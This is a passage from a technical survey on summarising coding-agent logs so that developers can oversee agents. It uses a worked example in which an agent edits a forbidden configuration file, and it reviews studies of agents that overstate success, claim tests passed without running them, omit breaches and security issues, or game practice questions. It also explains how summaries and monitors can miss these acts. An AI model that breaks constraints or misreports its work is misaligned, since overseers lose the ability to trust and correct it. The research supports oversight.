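In the third measure, *b* is the number of step boundaries in the summary, *h* is the number a person drew, and *m* is the number that match. In the fourth measure, a reader can identify an event if the summary itself shows what the agent did and to which file.

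For the example, take the five steps drawn by hand (events 1–4, 5–6, 7–12, 13–15 and 16–18) as the human reference, and count only event 11 as important. The methods from earlier sections then score as follows:

| Summary | Reduction | Coverage | Boundary agreement | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five steps, with events 7–12 headed "fix the parser" | 72% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| the same steps, in template sentences that list the files | 72% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
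| repeated sequences, named by action type | 39% | 100% | 0.57 | 0% |
| phase string | 50% | 83% | 0.31 | 0% |
| expert patterns, without the list of unmatched events | 67% | 94% | 0.67 | 0% |
| filter that drops activities occurring once | 39% | 61% | – | 0% |
| list of surviving writes | 89% | 11% | – | 100% |

The first summary is short, covers every event and divides the run exactly as a person would, but hides the breach completely. The second differs only in its wording. The list of surviving writes leaves out 16 of the 18 events but includes the forbidden file. Averaging the four measures into one score would be a mistake, because good results on the first three could make up for a zero on the last.

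Visibility is also the hardest property to measure, because someone has to read the whole of a real log to decide which events are important. A quicker test is to plant known breaches in copies of ordinary runs, summarise the copies, and count how many breaches appear in the summaries. The result would apply only to breaches like the planted ones. Boundary agreement also depends on a person's judgement, since someone else might divide the run differently.

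### Protecting listed events

The most direct remedy is a list of event types that the program must never merge. A developer might list deletions, pushes and edits to protected files, which in the example are events 16, 18 and 11. Giving each of these its own entry turns the five steps into nine entries: 1–4, 5–6, 7–10, 11, 12, 13–15, 16, 17 and 18. The reduction in log length falls from 72% to 50%.

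That is a large increase for a short run, but it should be smaller for a long one. A protected event in the middle of a step adds two entries, one for itself and one for the rest of the step. If the list covers 0.3% of the actions in a run of 1,000 events, the summary grows by about six entries. A longer list adds more entries. The program can also leave the steps whole and repeat the protected events in a separate list at the top. In the example, this takes eight entries and keeps "fix the parser" in one piece, with the forbidden edit above it.

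Rebmann and colleagues found that a weaker rule, which only prevents two chosen types of event from sharing a group, barely limited how much their program could simplify a log. The program reduced the number of activity types by 66% with the rule and by 67% without it. A broader rule, which required all the events in a group to share the same value of some attribute, lowered the reduction to 38%. They could test the broader rule on only four of their 13 logs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few precise rules limit simplification less than one broad rule.

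The protection must start when the program turns raw calls into named actions. A rule about settings.toml has no effect if the agent edits the file from a Python script and the program labels the call "run script". A safer program would also protect every call whose effects it cannot determine. This could add many entries for models that make most of their edits with inline Python.

### Listing the changes that survive

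Listing every file whose changes survive to the end of the run requires no rule about configuration. In the example, the list contains only parser.py and settings.toml, which is enough to show the breach. A program can compile the list from effect labels or, more reliably, by comparing the project's files before and after the run.

The list gets longer as the task gets larger. If an agent renames a function that 200 files use, one forbidden file is hard to spot among the other 199, although grouping the list by folder or file role would help. The list also leaves out anything other than a lasting change to a file, such as a push, a message to a customer or a configuration change that the agent later undid. It doesn't show when a change happened either. To learn that the test passed straight after the edit to settings.toml, the developer needs a link from the file to events 10, 11 and 12.

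### Marking the rare parts

A program can hide the details of unusual behaviour and still show where it happened. *Understanding Complex Process Models by Abstracting Infrequent Behavior*, by Chapela-Campa, Mucientes and Lama, describes a program that finds the small fragments of a process that recur in many cases. It keeps the events in those fragments and replaces each connected group of other events with a marker, which can store the original events for a reader to open.

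They prefer a marker to deletion because deleting an event connects the events on either side of it, which creates a path that never happened. For example, when the frequency filter removed event 11, it created a jump from event 10 to event 12. With a marker, the developer would read "test fails, rare behaviour, test passes" and know where to look.

The price is a model that describes less of the log. Chapela-Campa and colleagues report these results for two of their 11 logs:

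| Log | Model | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| sepsis patients, 18 activities | from the original log | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| | with rare behaviour in markers | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| a log with 385 activities | from the original log | 0.99 | below 0.05 |
| | with rare behaviour in markers | 0.24 | 0.54 |

These scores slightly understate how well the method works, because they compare the model with the original log, which contains no markers. But in the second log, only two markers stood for all the rare behaviour, and a fitness of 0.24 suggests that this behaviour made up most of the log. Markers that cover so much give the reader little idea of what to open.

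Markers also depend on a good definition of "rare". Seven activities occur only once in the 18-event run if their names include the file: the search, the reading of utils.py, the creation and deletion of the test, the commit, the push and event 11. A program that marked every step containing one of these would mark four of the five steps. If it compared the run with a few hundred other bug fixes, searches and commits would no longer look unusual, but "edit configuration" probably would.

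### Keeping the original events within reach

If every step in a summary links to its events in the full log by number, readers can still find what the summary leaves out. A developer who doubts the heading "fix the parser" can open it and find the edit to settings.toml. The software must store the full log, including any passwords or personal data in the tools' results, for as long as anyone may need the summary. Links also help only developers who open them, and "fix the parser" gives no reason to look further, so links work best together with markers or a list of protected events.

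Automated monitors can also read the raw record alongside a condensed version. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that judges whether an agent's run was unsafe. One model condenses the run into a small set of numbers meant to gather scattered warning signs, and a second model reads those numbers together with the raw record. The raw record remains the main input because compression "inevitably incurs information loss". As the material in one safety benchmark grew longer, the classifier's score fell from 79% to 76%, while that of a rival that kept a running memory fell from 78% to 55%. The two also differ in other ways, so the raw record may explain only part of the gap.

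Several levels of detail let a reader see more than the summary without reading the full log. In the example, the first level could show the five headings, the second the template sentences with files and results, and the third the 18 events. *A Methodology for Aligning Process Model Abstraction Levels and Stakeholder Needs* (2022) offers initial evidence from a logistics company's processes that different readers need different levels. But someone has to choose which level opens first, and many readers may never leave it, so protected events should appear at every level, even if that makes the shortest one longer.

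### Breaches that nobody listed

A program can protect only the events that someone has described to it, and instructions in ordinary language rarely specify those events exactly. "Do not change the configuration" clearly covers settings.toml, but it might not cover a file that lists the project's dependencies. The agent could also get the same effect as a configuration change without touching any configuration file, by writing a new default date order into parser.py or setting an environment variable before the tests. A rule about file names would miss both, and the list of surviving changes would show only the file that the agent was supposed to edit.

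Some instructions concern actions that change nothing. If the developer had told the agent not to open utils.py, event 3, one of several reads, would break that instruction. It would not appear among the surviving changes or in a list of deletions, pushes and protected edits. A developer who anticipated this could keep reads of that file in the abstracted log, but keeping all reads would restore much of the original log.

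Other breaches consist of several events, none of which is suspicious alone. Hong and colleagues call this compositional evidence. An agent might read a file of passwords to fix a login problem, copy some text into a report an hour later, and then upload the report to a public site. A list of single event types might show the upload but would not connect it to the earlier read of the password file.

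A language model could read the instruction and the log together and look for breaches that no rule describes, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *TrajAD* (2026) tested general-purpose models on runs containing planted errors, such as invalid tool arguments, endless loops and redundant actions. The models struggled to tell faulty runs from normal ones and did even worse at finding the exact step of the error. Newer models may do better, and breaking an explicit instruction may be easier to spot than a redundant action. But a supervisor needs the exact step, so for now a model's warnings should supplement the list of protected events, which keeps event 11 in the summary even if the model misses it.

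## Whether people understand abstracted logs better than raw ones

Reduction, coverage and visibility describe a summary, but researchers have to test it with readers to learn whether it helps them. Readers may want different things from it. A developer looking at the 18-event run might want to know a fact, such as how often the agent ran test_repro.py (four times), or to understand what the agent was trying to do between events 7 and 12. The developer might instead want only to decide whether to accept the work, which requires noticing the breach at event 11 without being prompted. A display can make the test count easy to find without making the breach easier to notice.

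Software engineers studied similar questions long before agents existed. In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* (2011), Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen gave one group of programmers an ordinary programming environment and another group the same environment plus a tool that draws execution traces. The second group took 22% less time and scored 43% higher on eight comprehension tasks. For *What Makes Process Models Understandable?* (2007), Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso questioned students at three European universities. The number of arrows in a model had an important influence on how well students understood it, which is a reason to prefer smaller graphs. Students' ratings of their own modelling skill were a poor guide to their performance, so studies that only ask readers how well they understood may be unreliable.

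### Finding facts

*Graphectory Viewer*, which colours a graph of actions by phase using rules and no language model, reports a test with five people. Their experience ranged from basic computer science to professional software development. Each person first used the command-line viewer that comes with SWE-agent and then the graph, with a different set of 25 runs each time. They had ten minutes for five tasks, each of which was to find a run with a certain feature:

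- a command repeated at least 20 times
- a thought that continues across consecutive steps
- at least two loops, each repeating the same command at least three times
- a thought of more than 700 characters that does not come before a submission
- a tool result of more than 20,000 characters

Participants got 2 of 25 answers right (8%) with the command-line viewer and 21 (84%) with the graph. Nobody finished with the viewer, while three participants finished with the graph, each in five to eight minutes.

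The difference is very large, but the comparison was biased in the graph's favour, as the paper partly acknowledges. All participants used the graph second, after practising the same tasks. The graph also shows some of the answers directly, because arrowhead size indicates the length of a thought and merging repeated actions into one node makes loops visible. The runs came from the scaffold and model pairing whose graphs shrink most when repeated actions are merged, by 28.2% on average, nearly twice the overall figure. None of the tasks involved phases, so the study supports drawing a run as a graph but not dividing it into localisation, patching and validation.

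Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, made a fairer comparison with eight participants. Their interface sorts a log into typed cards for reasoning, tool calls and results, and adds a timeline and a list of output files. It reorganises the log without summarising it. The baseline was the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent, and this dashboard contained the same kinds of information. Half of the participants started with each interface. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, one in which the agent had trained an image classifier and one in which it had refined a prompt for answering medical questions.

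Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, though a single score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. They were faster with the new interface on all five types of question, and the difference was statistically significant for questions about output files (74 seconds) and durations (59 seconds). The quiz told participants where to look, so the study measured how quickly people can find information once they know what they want and where it is.

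In one of the four runs, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the final prompt, a breach much like event 11. The prompt scored 1.00 on those questions and 0.42 on the test. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy by type of question, so it is unclear whether a reader would have noticed the breach unprompted.

### Understanding a run and explaining its failures

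Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked more than look-up questions in *From Watching to Steering*. They took ten extracts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents saw five extracts in OpenCode's terminal interface and five in VibeTrace, the researchers' own display. VibeTrace takes each action's type from OpenCode's records, connects the actions with arrows and marks failed ones in red.

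Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal, and their average time fell from 99.7 seconds to 44.0. This is the best evidence in these studies that a mechanically produced display can improve understanding as well as speed. But Yan and colleagues do not report an average for each kind of question, and much of the gain may come from questions about where an error occurred, which are easy to answer from the red marks. VibeTrace would not mark event 11 in red, because the edit succeeded.

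In a separate study, an experienced user of coding agents who was new to VibeTrace investigated a run in which an agent had compared two interface techniques but failed to produce the requested web page. The user quickly found three errors marked in red in the graph and opened each one, but turned to a written summary at the end of the run to learn why the page was missing. According to the summary, the agent had no tool for writing files. Yet the 12 developers whom Yan and colleagues had interviewed beforehand questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on observable actions.

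*DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that divides the work of a team of agents into plans, actions and operations, with short summaries that readers can follow down to the log. Twelve people who had built such systems had 20 minutes per case to work out why a team of five agents had answered a question wrongly. They found an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with a chronological log. They also agreed more with each other. Three people examined each case in each condition, and all three found 58% of the failures with the tool and 20% with the log. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see from individual log entries.

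Five participants mentioned using information that came from the agents themselves, such as the agents' views of their own progress. One participant noticed that the agents had counted a new plan as progress although it had retrieved nothing new. The agents' opinion was useful there because the participant could compare it with the underlying record.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested a system in which GPT-4 explains a failed run and a program adds a diagram of it. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failed runs: one as a raw log, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with the system's report.

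| Readers | Measure | Raw log | Chatbot explanation | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| technical | root cause correct | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| | minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| non-technical | root cause correct | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| | minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

These figures are weak evidence. The report names a root cause, so a reader can often get the right answer by repeating it. Ten people who each judge one failure cannot average 42% unless the graders gave partial credit, which Joshi does not describe. The paper also contradicts itself, counting one planning failure among 32 in one place and putting planning failures at 43.8% in another. Even a solid result would apply to explanations written by a language model, not to those a program assembles from the log by fixed rules.

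The largest study of very long runs measured only opinions. In *Atlas* (not the ATLAS that labels security-testing runs), Suh and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers to review two runs each on their own research questions. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Atlas shows a run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. The baseline, a chat window with a file viewer, contained the same directions in its text.

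On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the baseline. Median workload was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 out of 20 compared with 12.0. Participants said the abandoned directions had been hard to find in running text, and several chose one as their next experiment. But Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not show whether readers verified anything more accurately.

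The tree also depends on what the agent reports, because Atlas builds the branches from decision notes that the agent is instructed to write in each phase. These notes include the directions the agent is postponing or ruling out. If an agent dropped a direction without noting it, the tree would have no branch for it. Still, the tree can be more accurate than the chat summary. One of the six participants who went on using Atlas for about a week had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

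Favourable ratings are common in this field. Five people who tried *TraceView* (2026), a tool for labelling and drawing program repair runs, gave it a median of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs. They gave it a median of 4 for whether they could interpret its graph without guessing, but the lowest score was 1.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Most of these readers had a specific question to answer or knew that the agent had failed. A developer who comes back to a finished task usually has no specific question and hasn't been told of a failure. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three experiments, each with 12 employees of a technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, and its interface lists the agent's steps in words, groups them under summaries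 and shows screenshots.

In the first experiment, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work with this ordinary display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent wrote that there were three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, though the browser had added only two.

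In the shopping cart error, the agent described something that did not happen, and such errors may be common. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. Building a summary from the scaffold's record of calls and results, rather than from the agent's descriptions, would avoid repeating many of these errors.

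For the second experiment, the researchers showed participants finished tasks, some with wrong answers, and put one of three shorter designs beside the full list of steps:

| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | the main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | the answer explained in text, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
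| Specification | a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between designs, but when participants approved a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a serious problem for event abstraction, because it produces a sequence of sensible steps. "Find the fault, reproduce the bug, fix the parser, repair the failures elsewhere, clean up and publish" looks like the work of a careful programmer, and a developer could approve the 18-event run for that reason.

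The third experiment compared the ordinary display with a new one that combined the checklist and assumptions with links into the full list of steps. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with each display, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new display. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they accepted 22 of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary display and all 24 with the new one.

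With the new display, participants who recognised a wrong answer needed 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But when they missed one, their confidence in their judgement rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this increase. They also note that participants could open a browser and repeat the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

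The researchers made the annotations by hand from the agent's reasoning, without an independent check, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as complete got a green tick. The experiment therefore tested a better arrangement of the agent's own account. In the 18-event run, a checklist made this way could have a green tick beside "do not change the configuration" if the agent had claimed to follow that instruction. A program that compared the project's files before and after the run would put a red cross there. The experiment did not test how readers respond to ticks and crosses computed by a program.

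A red cross might matter because people react to visible failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass all the checks, or defective in a way that made checks fail. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed defects that passed and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

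The result from Dissanayake and colleagues is relevant to the example, although they did not compare log displays. The full test suite passes at event 15, so nothing prompts the developer to look further. A protected entry for settings.toml would do so, but such entries would have to be rare enough to stand out, because a summary that flags something in every run would soon be as easy to ignore as the log.

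### Which displays help with what

The studies support different conclusions for different kinds of display:

| Source of the display | Finding facts | Understanding a run or explaining a known failure | Noticing an unannounced problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| types, times and graphs computed from the log (*Graphectory Viewer*, Yan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | more accurate, and usually faster | more accurate and faster on mixed questions | not tested |
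| summaries or explanations in words (*DiLLS*, Joshi) | not tested | more failures and causes found | not tested |
| the agent's own account, rearranged (Suh and colleagues, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | not tested | higher self-ratings | as many wrong answers missed as before |

Even the top row is only indirect evidence for event abstraction. The three mechanical displays label actions by type, draw them and colour them, but leave nearly every action visible. None of the studies tested template sentences or groups of actions found from repeated sequences, expert patterns or constraints. The flowchart in the second experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues most resembles a short list of steps, and its readers missed the most errors. However, the researchers drew it by hand from the agent's account, and it did not single out rare or forbidden actions.

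A direct test would use real runs, half of them with a planted breach such as an edit to a protected file. Some readers would see the full log, some a list of steps, and some the same steps with protected events listed at the top. Each reader would say only whether they would accept the work. The test would need more judgements than any of these studies collected. Suppose readers catch 54% of breaches with one display, the rate in the third experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and 75% with a better one. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 80 independent judgements of flawed runs for each display, and the third experiment had 24.

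## The abstracted log compared with the agent's own report

Instead of an abstracted log, a reader can use the report that the agent writes anyway, which takes a few seconds to read. Several research groups have measured how much of a run such reports cover and how often they are wrong. Some of these measures also apply to an abstracted log, but the log scores better on them for reasons that have little to do with readability.

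### How much of a run the report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. They sorted the tool calls into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing task lists and sub-agents, and everything else. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each final report into separate claims. Rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and a model decided the roughly half of cases that the rules could not settle.

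Their first measure is

omission = 1 − (actions that some claim matches / actions in the log)

Mean omission across 5,115 sessions was 0.906, largely because reports are much shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so even an honest report of that length cannot score below 0.93 for such a session. Omission is also a poor warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

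The second measure, recoverability, is the score of a model that sees only the report and lists the types of action it implies:

recoverability = 2*o* / (*g* + *n*)

Here *g* is the number of actions the model lists, *n* is the number in the log, and *o* is the number in both when counted by type. The mean was 0.202 across 5,289 sessions.

The 18-event example is typical on both measures. The agent claims that it fixed date parsing in parser.py and that the full test suite passes. These two claims match two events, so omission is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. A reader would infer one write and one command from them, but the log has four reads or searches, five writes and nine commands, so recoverability is (2 × 2) / (2 + 18), or 0.20.

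### The same scores for an abstracted log

An abstracted log covers every event by construction, but it appears to omit some under the rule that a claim can match only one action. "Fix the parser" would match only one of the six events in its group. The rule also undercounts what the agent's report covers, since the report's first claim plausibly refers to all three edits to parser.py. The table therefore gives omission under the original rule and under a looser one that credits a claim with every event it covers. The template account states paths, counts and results in fixed sentences, and the list of counts is "four reads or searches, five writes, nine commands".

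| Account of the example | Omission, one event per claim | Omission, all events covered | Recoverability | Names settings.toml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent's report | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.20 | no |
| five step headings | 0.72 | 0 | 0.43 | no |
| template account | 0.22 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| list of counts | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 | no |

(The 0.43 assumes that a reader infers one action from each heading.)

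The list of counts has perfect recoverability, yet it is dull, explains nothing and hides the forbidden edit at event 11. These measures test coverage, but not whether the account is readable or covers the events that matter. The abstracted log's high scores are therefore no evidence that a developer would prefer it or learn more from it.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Many agents announce a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether the final report drifts back towards that plan when the agent has done something else. They wrote the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* as sequences of action types and compared them by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that occurs in both in the same order:

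divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

drift = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Divergence is zero if the agent carried out every planned step in order. Drift, which the paper calls repair, is positive if the report fits the plan better than the log does.

Suppose the agent in the example had planned to read parser.py, look up the date library's documentation online, edit the parser and run the tests. It never used the network, so only three of the four planned steps appear in the log, and divergence is 0.25. Its report implies a write and a command, which fit the plan and the log equally well, so drift is zero. If the report had also included "I checked the library's documentation", all three claims would fit the plan but only two would fit the log, and drift would be 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

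Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median drift was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions had positive drift. Drift rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to follow the log when agents kept to their plans and to resemble the abandoned plans when they did not.

The definitions guarantee part of this pattern. If every planned step occurs in the log in order, any sequence that fits the plan also fits the log, so drift cannot be positive. More generally, drift can be no higher than divergence × |*P*| / |*R*|, so the maximum possible drift rises with divergence whatever the agent writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but this control does not remove the dependence. Repeating the analysis with reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the correlation comes from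 the way agents write.

An account that lists actions in log order cannot present planned actions as completed ones, because it includes only what the log recorded. But if the software takes step names from the agent's to-do list, a heading such as "check the documentation" could appear above events in which the agent never checked any documentation.

### A model judge that favoured the agent

Omission and drift do not measure whether a claim is true. The model that matched claims to actions also labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by the log, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of these labels by hand. The model labelled 66 claims as supported, and the human coder labelled 36. Their labels matched for 55 claims (kappa = 0.185). In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model labelled the claim as supported and the coder did not.

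They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% of all claims that the model rated as unsupported, and say the true share is probably higher because the model was lenient. They keep the omission result because leniency could only have raised the number of matched actions. They also do not infer that drift is deliberate or that reports with high drift are wrong about outcomes.

Most of the claims that failed the hand check reported a result without the action that would have produced it. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any. Another said it had pushed its changes, but the last relevant commands in its log only displayed the state of the project. An abstracted log would show no test run in the first session and no push in the second, though a reader would still have to notice that they were missing.

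### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work. In more than a quarter of those, it had also broken an explicit constraint, the combination that makes event 11 dangerous. The share of episodes with misreporting grew over time as the overall rate of problems fell, but the growth was not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions alone. The study covers only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned.

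Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of these cases of misreporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This left 339 claims that they could compare with the records:

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| overstated success | 69.3% | the agent calls a task "Done" after pushing the work to the wrong branch |
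| misreported observation | 13.3% | the agent counts 14 pending to-do items when there are ten |
| faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | the agent blames one audio component for a silence that several could have caused |
| misattributed evidence | 8.3% | the agent calls a new release healthy, but the health check concerned the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. Some of the agents that made overstatements had also done real work. For example, the agent that pushed to the wrong branch had merged the changes and passed 225 tests.

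Users caught these cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues also annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%) and three or more in 57. One author made the annotations and another checked them. Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% figure as a description of their sample, which leaves out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the available records.

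They also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log and return a verdict with the relevant excerpts. Its instructions follow the four types in the table. They tested it on 2,356 claims against the same model with only a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
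| alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| average F1 for faithful and unfaithful claims | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The published scores imply that about 484 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and raised about 42 false alarms. It did far better than the judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested, which accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected. A stronger model and more specific instructions probably explain much of the difference, although the two studies also selected and labelled their claims differently. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make its scores too high.

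A detector of false claims can miss omissions, such as the forbidden edit to settings.toml in the example. It might flag "I fixed date parsing in parser.py", because the new test passed only after that edit. But if the agent had written just "The full test suite passes", its report would be true and the detector would have nothing to flag. Finding the omitted edit requires starting from the log.

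An abstracted log would correct many of the misreported observations and some of the misattributed evidence, because the records often contain counts, paths, branches and versions. It would help less with overstated success, the most common type. In one case, an agent tested a plug-in with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in still hung in the real program. The log entry "ran the start-up test; it passed" would have been true and would have left out the false assurance, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent never tried the plug-in in the real program.

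### Checking the word "fixed" against the tests

Simple rules can catch some overstatements without a language model. TraceProbe flags an "unsupported completion claim" when a run's final text contains "fixed", "done" or "resolved" but no check succeeded after the last source edit. It flagged 8.1% of runs on the main benchmark and 5.4% on the harder one. Shu and colleagues stress that a flag does not show whether the claim is true, since an untested fix may still work.

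The prevalence figures are hard to interpret because TraceProbe rarely recognises a successful check. If this pattern relies on the same test of success, nearly every run counts as unchecked, and the 8.1% mostly measures how often agents use one of three words. The pattern would miss an agent that wrote "the bug no longer occurs".

The agent in the example uses the word "fixed", but the rule raises no alarm because the full test run passes at event 15, after the last source edit at event 14. If the agent had stopped after event 14 and sent the same report, the rule would have flagged it. A developer would want that warning, provided the parser could reliably tell whether a test had passed.

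The order of edits and runs matters when checking an agent's report against the log. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the coding agents' final reports with the records. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

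### What each account can answer

A user who comes back to a finished task is likely to ask what changed, what the agent tried, whether it tested the result, what it skipped and why it acted as it did. For the example, the answers are:

| Question | Agent's report | Template account |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | parser.py | parser.py and settings.toml |
| What did the agent try? | no answer | two edits to parser.py, after each of which the new test still failed |
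| Did it test the result? | the full suite passes | the full suite passed after the last edit; two tests had failed before it |
| What did it skip? | no answer | no answer without a list of expected steps |
| Why did it act this way? | to fix date parsing | no answer |

The template account is clearly better on the first two questions. On the third, both accounts are accurate, but the template account also gives the order of the edits and test runs. Neither shows whether the tests cover the behaviour the user cares about.

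Skipped work is hard to detect from a log because an action that never happened leaves no event. A program needs a rule, a prescribed procedure or a known total to compare the log with. In a test of document review, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the documents claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them. The entry "read 40 of 500 documents" would expose such a claim, but the software needs the total number of documents to produce it.

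An agent could volunteer this information, since it may know what it left undone. In the SWE-chat sessions, however, only 5.3% of claims were about something the agent had not done. Agents can also leave out what they have noticed. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted a file that ran untrusted code. In 49 of the 62 trials where the code ran, the agent finished without reporting the security issue, and in three other reports it denied that the code had run.

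### What the narrative contributes

The agent's report is strongest on the last question. A log can show that an edit to settings.toml came after two failed tests, but not that the agent made the edit because of them. It also lacks the agent's view of which attempt mattered, which result was surprising and what the user should decide next. Software could supply the overall purpose by copying the user's request to the top of an abstracted log, but this would not explain the reasons for individual steps.

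The agent could have reported the same run differently, as "The date order in settings.toml was wrong, so I changed it, although you had asked me not to. Please check whether that is acceptable." These two sentences give the breach, the reason for it and the decision the developer has to make. No template account of the 18 events would convey these as well. The agent's explanation could still be wrong, but the developer would know which file to open.

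An agent's own report is useful partly because it is short. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled each step of 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The average run had 12.26 steps, and a person needed only 3.09 of them to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts. A short account of the steps needed for verification would serve a user better than a complete one. High omission can therefore reflect good judgement, and the omission measure does not distinguish this from concealment.

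Most of what agents write is also true. In the study of unfaithful reports, the records supported about four in five claims, and annotators found no unfaithful claims in nearly 63% of the sampled reports. Users can't tell which reports those are without checking, but they would lose a lot of accurate and useful explanation if they discarded the narrative.

### Linking each claim to the steps behind it

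A combined display could keep the agent's sentences and attach the relevant part of the log to each one. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system of this kind for Codex. It copies the session's log unchanged, groups the records into small units of work, and groups those into phases such as "inspect", "execute", "validate" and "claim". Arrows with labels like "produces", "checked by" and "supports" connect the units. A reader can start at a claim, follow an arrow back to a test or file, and open the original record.

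In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library. The first version passed a test run. The agent then noticed that the function handled missing data badly, fixed it and ran another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned only one passing run. The linked log showed which test covered which behaviour, which readers need to know to judge what a claim like "the tests pass" includes.

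Only the bottom layer of this system is mechanical. A language model groups the records and draws the arrows that connect them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the groupings and arrows can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the records visible. They have not tested the system with readers.

Other designs make more of the link checkable:

- *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires each claim to come with a type of evidence and an exact location. A program compares exact claims, such as a stored amount of $20,000, with the value at that location. A separate model judges claims that need interpretation and sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the program cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.
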